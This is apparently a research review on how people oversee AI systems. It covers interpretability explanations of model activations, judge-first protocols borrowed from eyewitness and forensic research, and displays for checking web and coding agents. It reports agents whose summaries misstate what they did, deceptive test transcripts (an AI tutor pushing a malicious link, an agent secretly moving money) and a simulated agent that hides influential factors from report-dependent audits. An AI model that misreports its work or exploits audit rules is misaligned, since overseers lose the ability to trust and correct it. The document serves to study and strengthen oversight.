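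| Model described | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard training | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly: standard training | Questions answered correctly: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims for all three models, and its texts remained about as informative, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may explain part of the improvement, and that a richer reward does not guarantee that the claims are true.

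Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct approach, using an AI judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer became vague. One passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA placed it at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. The vague text may be safer for an overseer because it claims less, but it also gives them less to investigate.

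A short period of this supervision at the end of training made claims more accurate with little added vagueness. Its one measurable drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that researchers had inserted directly into the activations. Those concepts were in the model's state but not in the text, so the judge's reward may have discouraged the verbalizer from mentioning anything that wasn't in the text. If so, training an NLA to agree with the transcript could make it less able to reveal information that is missing from the transcript.

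### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a text is true. In its example, a description lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, a researcher could delete the claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction score much worse. The paper compares this to a witness whose description lets police pick out a suspect but doesn't cover what the suspect did that night.

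Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the wording of an explanation matters. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it, in a separate instruction, that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. They then edited the NLA text to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This shows that the edited words corresponded to something that influences the model's choice, but not that this is a belief about rewards. The number test was also fragile, since the model's original preference for even numbers did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

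Denamganaï used lineups of texts to test the distinction between identifying and explaining. Each lineup contained an NLA's own description of an activation and up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each text, and the text with the closest reconstruction won. When the alternatives described other conversations, the NLA's own text won all 320 comparisons. Against a copy in which another model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%.

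The reconstructor's error depended more on a description's wording than on its meaning. Changing one claim to a false one increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor way to find one false detail in an otherwise good description.

However, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original text was true. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which Lek and colleagues found 92.6% of claims unsupported or contradicted. Many of the claims it treated as true were probably also false, and there is no reason to expect reconstruction to favor one false claim over another. So the 60.2% may understate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model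 intended.

The critics propose reporting the two kinds of content separately. A reader would see which words identify the activation and which are meant to explain it, and would treat the explanations as hypotheses until someone tested them. To test one, a researcher could edit it, add the resulting difference to the model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted. The report would also give the share of checkable claims that proved false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest.

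### Anthropic's reading rules

Anthropic's researchers trust the broad themes of these texts more than names, quotations and other details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs in the texts for several neighbouring tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). They check claims about the conversation against the transcript, and try to confirm any important finding by another method.

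Some evidence supports the first two rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI judge check claims about ordinary passages, and themes were right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. They also compared the NLA's texts for the last ten tokens of each passage, and claims that recurred were more likely to be true. All of this evidence concerns claims about the passage, so applying the rules to a model's motives assumes that the same pattern holds there.

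The case of the rigged arithmetic tool shows how the rules can prevent a mistake. Some of the NLA texts mentioned deception, and an auditor who read only one of those might have concluded that the model planned to deceive the user. But the texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not just before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict without planning to deceive anyone.

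Repetition across these texts is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information and one verbalizer describes them all. The verbalizer may repeat the same mistake, so ten texts that agree may be little better evidence than one.

Relying on themes has a different weakness, because an account can get the main themes right just by summarising the preceding text. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin suggesting that the released NLAs mostly produce such summaries. An accurate theme is therefore much better evidence about the model's state when it couldn't have come from the transcript, as with the references to Russian that came before any mention of vodka.

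Independent confirmation is the strongest safeguard, but it is hardest to get where overseers most need it. An auditor can check a claim about a rigged tool by other means. But if a model has a secret aim that nobody planted, there may be no training document to find and no known answer to compare with the model's account. Anthropic acknowledges that false claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than invented details about a conversation.

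Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its researchers do not fully trust an NLA finding until they have tried to corroborate it independently.

### The missing experiment on human auditors

None of these studies measured whether NLA texts bias human auditors. AI agents investigated the model with the hidden motive, AI judges answered the questions about passages, and Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a human monitor. People may be more sceptical than these AI systems, or they may find a vivid description of a model's thoughts harder to disregard.

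An experiment could use cases in which researchers have arranged the cause of a model's behaviour, such as a rigged tool or a misleading hint. Experienced auditors would read the transcript and logs, choose the most likely cause from a list and rate their confidence. The evidence should be good enough for most of them to choose correctly. Researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

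- extra time with the same evidence;
- accurate NLA texts, in which researchers had checked every claim about the cause;
- the same texts with one false claim about the cause, in the same style;
- texts that the verbalizer produced from a copy of the model with random internal settings.

All the auditors would then choose again. The main result would be the share of correct first choices that became wrong after the false claim, minus the share that became wrong with extra time alone. If auditors switched to the cause named in the false text, the error would resemble a witness picking an innocent man who looks like a misleading composite. Some cases should have no fault, just as experiments on witnesses need lineups without the culprit. These cases would show whether the texts made auditors worse at recognising faults or only more willing to report them.

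The group with texts from a randomised model would test how much style alone persuades people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes several interpretation methods that produce believable explanations even for networks with random settings. If auditors found texts from a randomised model as convincing as real ones, their impression that a text is true would be very weak evidence that it is.

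If 10% of correct first choices became wrong with extra time and 25% did after a false claim, the experiment would need about 100 correct first choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each auditor judged several cases. Some auditors should also read the NLA texts without making a first choice, because committing to an answer might change how they respond to what they read next.

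A second part could test whether people learn anything from accurate texts that they couldn't learn from the transcript. Denamganaï suggests altering a model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, for example by pushing the model towards a different persona. Auditors who read only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling the two states apart, so any success with the NLA texts would have to come from the activations. Researchers would first need to confirm by another method, such as examining how the model continues the conversation, that the change produced the intended state.

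## Whether judging first protects the judge

Researchers most often propose protecting overseers by having them record a judgment before they see the AI's account. A developer would inspect the agent's files and log, decide whether to approve the work, and only then read the summary. Going over the evidence could fix it more firmly in the developer's memory, making a false summary easier to notice. Even if that memory fades, the written verdict could later show what the developer concluded from the evidence before reading the summary.

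### Recalling a face before seeing a composite

Davies and Jenkins tested a version of this on witnesses in 1985, in the second of their two follow-ups to the shoplifting experiment. Participants watched a film of the crime and filled in a checklist about the thief's face before or after seeing a composite. According to Sporer and colleagues, a misleading composite did much less harm to people who had filled in the checklist first. They gave more correct answers about the face and picked fewer lookalikes from the lineup.

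The lineup is the better of the two tests. A composite can't affect answers someone has already written down, and people who answer the same questions twice may just repeat themselves.

The protection was probably only partial. About 30% of the people who saw a misleading composite picked a lookalike, counting both those who had filled in the checklist first and those who hadn't. If the two groups were the same size and filling in the checklist first had prevented every mix-up, 60% of the other group would have had to pick a lookalike, but even in the original experiment the rate was only 41%.

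In 1988, Gibling and Davies tested another kind of help with 194 participants. A guided interview took witnesses back through the event, and slides of the scene helped them picture it again. This greatly reduced the misleading composite's harmful effect but did not remove it. Sporer and colleagues say the interview came before the composite, but the original paper's title, *Reinstatement of Context Following Exposure to Post-event Information*, suggests that it came afterwards. If so, the experiment shows that witnesses can partly recover from a misleading composite, but provides little evidence about judging first.

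Neither experiment tested whether early recall protects an innocent suspect when the thief is absent. Vredeveldt and Tredoux describe the harm from composites as relatively easy to reverse, which seems optimistic given how few experiments have tested this.

Witnesses can also reread an early description just before the lineup. In an experiment that Sporer and colleagues cite, 85.0% of people who reread their own description made the right choice, compared with 62.5% of people who had never written one. The gain appeared whether or not the culprit was in the lineup, so greater willingness to pick someone can't explain it. The experiment shows that writing and rereading a description can help memory, but it did not use composites, so it doesn't show whether they help a witness resist a misleading picture.

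### When describing a face does harm

Describing a face can also make people worse at recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a bank robber from a film were 25% worse at picking him from a lineup than people who listed US states and capitals.

The effect was smaller when many laboratories repeated the work. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) found that people who described the robber straight after the film were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him. When they described him 20 minutes later, the drop was 16 points.

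Those lineups always included the robber, so the drop could have come from caution. In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added tests without him. The table gives their results for showups, where the witness sees only one person. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

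| Group | Picked the robber | Picked an innocent man | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described him at once | 57% | 18% | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Control for that group | 65% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Described him after 20 minutes | 43% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Control for that group | 68% | 25% | 1.14 | 0.10 |

Describing the robber made people more cautious whether they did it right away or later, but only the later description also made them less able to tell him from other people. Lineups gave a similar result. People who described him right away did about as well as their control group. Those who waited picked him 38% of the time, compared with 62% for their control group, and were significantly worse at telling him from innocent people.

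Wilson and colleagues think that late descriptions do harm because they are vague. People who wrote immediately used more words that distinguished the robber from the other men in the lineup. When 128 new participants tried to find him from someone else's description alone, 14% succeeded with an early description and 3% with a late one. Guessing would give about 13%, so even the early descriptions were of little use to a stranger. The lack of a break could also explain the harm, because people who wrote late went straight on to the test, while the others had a 20-minute break first.

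If the same holds for overseers, they should make detailed notes while the evidence is fresh. A developer who writes only that the run looked fine has recorded almost nothing that would conflict with a false summary. Davies and Jenkins also warned that a witness's first description may offer no protection if it contains wrong features or leaves out important ones. Rereading it could then strengthen the witness's mistake.

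### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has a stricter form of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) use the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to explain why it is needed. FBI examiners wrongly identified a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings as his, and were "100%" certain of the match.

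A computer search had picked out Mayfield's prints as similar. The examiners then compared them side by side with the print from Madrid, so what they saw in one could influence what they saw in the other. They also knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already made it. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory later emphasized a linear approach more, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

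The steps below combine the original method, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* outlines, with an expanded version that Dror and Kukucka published in 2021:

1. Someone who will not do the analysis sorts the incoming information and holds back whatever is irrelevant, such as a suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features.
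3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may change the first analysis only within set limits, and documents every change.
5. Other relevant information follows in a planned order, and the examiner records what arrived and when.

Under the expanded version, information should come earlier if it is less likely to push the examiner towards a conclusion, less open to interpretation and more relevant to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues offer a worksheet for rating information on each criterion from 1 to 5. They give a suspect's confession 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance, and the sample from the crime scene 1 for both.

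They also recommend that a second examiner check the work without knowing the first one's conclusion, so that the two opinions are independent.

A developer could apply the same rules to an agent's work. They would read the changed files and test results first, then the log, and finally the agent's own summary. They would write a verdict before opening the summary and note the reason for any later change to it. A second reviewer would reach their own verdict before seeing the summary or the developer's verdict.

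The criteria do not always settle the order. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would examine three pieces of evidence about a child's allegation of abuse: a video of the child's interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Otgaar and colleagues think the method implies taking the video first, then the transcript, then the suspect's statement. Only 16 chose that order, while 19 put the transcript first and the video second. Some of those who put the video later worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded method at crime scenes.

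### A test with death investigators

The experiments that Quigley-McBride and colleagues tabulate mostly show that context biases examiners. That is a good reason to protect examiners in some way, but testing whether judging first protects them requires comparing different orders.

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) tested 252 people who work on death investigations. Each participant received four cases of a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the background story and scene photographs suggested suicide to some and homicide to others. Some saw the autopsy photographs first and others the context first. They gave a verdict after each stage and could not change the earlier one.

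The context still influenced people's final verdicts when they judged the autopsy first. The table shows the share of final verdicts that matched what the context suggested, calculated from the published counts.

| What the context suggested | Context first, autopsy second | Autopsy first, context second |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 68% |
| Homicide | 59% | 80% |

People who first gave a verdict on the autopsy alone ended up with verdicts closer to what the context suggested than people who started with the context. The information people saw last seems to have influenced them more. Dror and colleagues calculate that verdicts changed by 45.4% when the context came second and by 16.3% when it came first. These figures come from group totals, in which opposite changes cancel out, so the share of people who changed their minds could be higher.

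The experiment is a poor test of resistance to misleading information, because the context was partly relevant. A witness's account may show who fired a gun when a photograph of the wound does not, so changing the verdict could be the right response. The exact percentages are also less reliable because more than a third of the final answers were missing in every group and case.

Judging first did not protect the judges, but it preserved a record of what the autopsy alone could support. In one case, 2 of 39 people called the death a suicide after seeing only the autopsy. After the same group read a story suggesting suicide, 28 of 38 did. Anyone who read both sets of verdicts would know that the conclusion rested on the story and would look for other evidence that the story was true.

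Some of the changes in such a record would happen anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

### Anchors before or after the evidence

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, found the opposite pattern, in which what came first had more influence. Their 289 participants estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Nile. For each one, they read background information and saw an anchor, a number that was clearly too high or too low. The anchor came before the background in half of the design and after it in the other half.

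Wu and colleagues measured anchoring with an index:

anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

An index of 0 means the person answered with the anchor, and an index of 1 means the estimate was as far from the anchor as the truth was. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. Reading the background first therefore reduced the pull of the anchor but probably didn't remove it. Every group saw an anchor, so it is hard to tell how far from 1 people would have been without one.

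The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Wu and colleagues report a d of 0.52, where d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.23, so the averages imply

d = (0.68 − 0.51) / √((0.20² + 0.23²) / 2) ≈ 0.79

The reported test statistic, t = 6.42, gives a similar answer. With two groups of about equal size,

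d ≈ 2 × 6.42 / √289 ≈ 0.76

A d of 0.52 would require a t of about 4.42. The reported confidence interval, 0.36 to 0.68, is also narrower than a sample of this size would normally produce.

This discrepancy matters because Wu and colleagues present the d of 0.52 as confirmation of their theory. They had predicted a d between 0.35 and 0.55 from a mathematical account of how language models process text in order. If the averages and the t value are right, the effect was larger than they predicted. If d is right, some of the other figures are wrong. Either way, the results point towards less anchoring when the evidence comes first.

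In a second experiment with 175 people, the effect of order was largest in the third of participants with the lowest working memory capacity, which is the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else (d = 0.61). The effect was smaller in the third with the highest capacity (d = 0.24). Order also mattered more when people had to remember six digits during the task rather than two. An overseer who is supervising several agents at once might therefore gain more from seeing the evidence first.

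But nobody in these experiments gave an estimate before seeing the anchor. The experiments tested reading order, and a person can read the evidence first without committing to a judgment. People also had good reason to ignore the anchors, which were bad numbers, whereas the death investigators had reason to use the context they received. That difference may explain why the first item had more influence in one experiment and the last item in the other. An AI's summary could resemble either the anchors or the context, since it may be wrong and unsupported or a useful source.

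### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before adopting its answer. In one version people answered first, in another they waited for the AI's answer, and in a third they had to ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and explanation immediately. The main comparison combined the three versions, so it does not isolate the effect of answering first. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

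*The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. The experiments varied only whether participants saw the support before or after making their own judgment. When the support was wrong, participants who saw it first were less accurate. This is good evidence that answering first can protect people from an AI's errors, at least on short cases that they can judge for themselves.

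Experiments in medicine are less favourable to judging first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to have made them more reluctant to agree with the AI in general, rather than better at telling when it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, so an early answer may have made them less open to any correction.

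A later trial found no significant difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Average scores were 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. When an AI is that accurate, average scores tell us little about how people handle its occasional mistakes.

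In the experiments with fictional patients and with GPT-4.5, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many participants still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so even more participants might have done so without answering first. Still, the experiments show that answering first is weak protection against a persuasive AI.

The experiment on greenhouse gas figures can't show whether judging first protects annotators, because every worker saw the AI's figure from the start. A fair test would have some workers extract the figure themselves before seeing the AI's. A third group would read the table first but write nothing down, to separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of reading the evidence first.

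### The price of an early verdict

If answering first mainly makes people more stubborn, its value depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgments and is right 70% of the time without help, while the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the overseer's. The overseer will be wrong and the AI right in 270 cases, and the overseer will be right and the AI wrong in 70.

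Suppose committing first makes the overseer 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether the AI is right or wrong. The overseer keeps 14 more correct answers but also leaves 54 more mistakes uncorrected. The protocol is worthwhile only if adopting one of the AI's errors does at least about four times as much harm as missing one of its corrections. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the overseer keeps 56 more correct answers and leaves 36 more mistakes uncorrected, so the protocol improves accuracy.

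Missed corrections can be common, as in the trial where kidney specialists left uncorrected more than half of the mistakes that GPT-5 could have fixed. The doctors with AI all answered before seeing its suggestions, so the trial can't show whether they would have accepted more of them if they had seen them first. But Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. Those who first favoured acquittal tended to acquit, and those who first voted guilty were more likely to convict.

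Judging first may also take time. The veterinary radiologists did not take longer when they had to answer first, but they could see the evidence in an X-ray at once. A developer might need hours to judge an agent's log without the summary, which was supposed to save that work. One compromise is to judge first only when a mistake would be serious, and in a random sample of the other cases. The developer could use the sample to measure how often summaries change their mind, then look more closely at those cases to see how often the change was for the better.

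On some tasks, an overseer has no useful first judgment to record. The high school graduates who checked answers to the engineering entrance exam could barely tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. If they had been required to judge first, they would have done little more than guess, and might then have defended the guess. On such tasks, an overseer could record something narrower, such as which files the agent should have changed or which test result would reveal a fault.

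An auditor could read the transcript and write down the most likely cause of a model's behaviour before opening an NLA text. The note would record an opinion the text could not have influenced, but it would not help the auditor check claims about the model's thinking that go beyond the transcript.

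## Whether changing what the overseer is shown works better

If overseers judge first, they see the AI's account later, but a misleading account is no less misleading. The alternative is to change what they are shown. In the Google DeepMind experiments, search results and quotations without a verdict helped people check facts, while arguments on both sides of an answer had mixed results. A display might also offer two answers instead of one, break a hard question into easier ones, or list the choices that an agent made without asking.

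### Two likely answers instead of one

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sets. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long reading passages, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively. More than 420 people recruited online answered without help, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the model's most common answer was right 68.9% of the time, and the human majority was right 49.9%.

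The researchers then tested assistance on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. They showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 43.5% | 19.3% |
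| Its two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The gain of 17.4 points when the AI was right was statistically significant, but the gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong was not. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of over-reliance. But the lack of a significant gain doesn't show harm, and a large loss is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts clearly did harm in the Google DeepMind experiments, but those experiments used different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that showing two answers is safer than showing one.

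When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, presumably because one of the suggestions was sometimes correct. When they rejected both, they were right 28.9% of the time. Unaided people did no better than either group on these questions, so many of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

The suggestions did harm on some questions. On 15 of them, both suggestions were wrong, and the assisted majority answered incorrectly while the unaided majority answered correctly. On 18 others, the assisted majority was right despite two wrong suggestions. People also seemed to anchor on the first suggestion. On some of the puzzles and science questions they got wrong, the second suggestion was correct.

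The display helped groups much less than individuals. When three people voted on each question, the majority was right 35.2% of the time without help and 38.5% with the two answers. The voters had all seen the same two answers, so they may have made more of the same mistakes. On questions that involved looking up facts, individuals were right slightly more often with help (22 out of 60, up from 19), but the majority was right on only 6 of the 20 questions, down from 9.

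### Breaking a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answer them, and rate its confidence in each answer. People had to supply an answer wherever the model's confidence was below 0.8 and could change the other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

The table shows how many questions the majority got right, calculated from the published percentages.

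| Type of question | Questions | Unaided | Two AI answers | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

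Subtasks helped most when a question was a chain of separate facts that people could look up one at a time. The improvement on reading passages is less impressive than it looks. The model sent people only 0.5% of those subtasks, so the ten right answers were nearly all its own work, and it also got ten right when it worked alone.

The paper's introduction reports a gain of zero points on deception, but its detailed results show accuracy falling to zero on all three sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The people had to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously,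 but none of the subtasks were about that.

About a third of the transcripts in the full sets were honest, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would probably have got a few right. A score of zero suggests the final answers did not address the question. The researchers suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, but they have not tested this.

The same thing could happen to a developer who reviews an agent's work with an AI-written checklist. If every item is about whether a step is complete, the developer may never consider whether the agent should have taken that step.

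### Three displays for checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the display tedious to review, especially after doing something else while the agent worked.

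In the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a citation display, which justified the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots;
- a specification display, which listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
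|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification display both when the agent was right and when it was wrong, and greater caution alone would not produce that result. But they also took longest with this display, and each display came with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks shown with the specification display may have been easier to judge. The gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgments out of 23.

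Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that the agent misread the page. But people who saw only requirements and assumptions sometimes lost track of what the agent had done and went back to the full list of actions more often.

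The final design therefore linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant actions and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this design and four with a version of the existing display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

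Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 seconds with the old one, though the uncertainty range included no difference. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from tasks where the agent was right. Participants caught 13 of the 24 errors with either design.

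Their confidence changed more. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Existing display | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Caught an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

With the existing display, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right. With the new design, they were about equally confident either way, so a low confidence rating no longer helped identify the answers that most needed rechecking. The numbers are small, and the increase in confidence after missed errors is only just statistically significant.

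The ticks may be partly responsible. They reflected the agent's own record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The new design made the agent's claims easier to read but no more reliable. The experiment may also understate what a good display can do, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves.

### What developers read instead

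In practice, developers often skip the detailed record. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four shortcuts that they took when reviewing an agent's finished work:

- they treated its plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it had done;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
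- they skimmed its code, reasoning and summaries for signs of trouble;
- they trusted it when they were working with tools or languages they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as practical ways to cope with more material than anyone could read. The interviews record what developers say they do, but they don't measure how many errors the developers miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check.

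*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the first shortcut. It compared agents' plans and final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but these covered no more or less of the work when the developer later had to correct it, so their coverage gave no sign that the work would need correcting.

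Overall, the reports were no more similar to the plans than to the work. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A developer who reads both the plan and the report may therefore take their agreement as confirmation that the agent followed the plan, even in sessions where it did something else. The comparison sorted actions into only six broad types, such as reading a file or running a command, so it can't show whether a particular report was misleading.

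Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used an AI judge to count false claims in the reports, but discarded the result after checking 99 of its verdicts by hand. The judge had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that they found the log did not support. Having another model compare the summary with the log is therefore not yet a safe substitute for a person checking the log.

Giving reviewers the whole log does not solve the problem either, at least when the reviewers are AI models. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested six models on coding work in which an agent had left something out. The full log did not give any of them the best balance between catching omissions and accepting good work, and Qwen-32B caught only 17% of omissions with it. When the experimenters named the missing item on 15 artificial examples, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53% to 100%, and the much smaller Llama-8B's rose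 from 7% to 100%. However, the experimenters already knew what was missing, which a real reviewer would have to find out.

People can also overlook a fault when they have evidence of it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. Some participants obtained evidence that revealed the defect and still failed to deal with it.

### Checks that ignore the explanation

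An overseer who can't check everything will tend to check what the AI's explanation presents as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can reward an AI for leaving things out. The paper recommends choosing at least some checks regardless of what the explanation says, which it calls report-independent auditing.

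Suppose a model recommends one of two job candidates, then rates how much each factor mattered from 0 to 1. A verifier can test a factor by changing it and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Let p be the importance that the model reports and Δ the true chance that changing the factor changes the answer. The verifier tries n changes, finds that a share D of them alter the answer, and deducts (p − D)² from the model's score. The average deduction is

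(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first part penalizes a false report. The second part is noise from testing only a few changes, and even an honest model loses that amount every time the verifier checks a factor.

Say changing the candidate's race alters the recommendation half of the time, and the verifier tries three changes. A model that honestly reports 0.5 loses 0.25/3, or about 0.083, when the verifier checks this factor. A model that reports 0 loses 0.25 + 0.083, or about 0.333. But if the verifier checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, it never checks one with a report of 0. Hiding the factor then costs nothing, while honesty costs 0.083 per check. If the verifier picks factors at random, hiding costs four times as much as honesty. (In the paper's own hiring example, every factor changes the answer either always or never. There is then no noise, and honesty only ties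 with hiding.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that always chose the report with the best expected score, using results from 4,000 cases:

| How the verifier chose its checks | Share of factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% |
| Without regard to the report | 100% |
| 10% without regard to the report, the rest in proportion | about 98% |

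Under the first rule, the agent reported the other 36.9% of factors as having no importance. The 63.1% may be mostly factors that had no influence, for which 0 is the honest answer. If so, the agent hid nearly all the factors that mattered. The mixed rule needs no extra checks because it only reserves a few of the existing ones.

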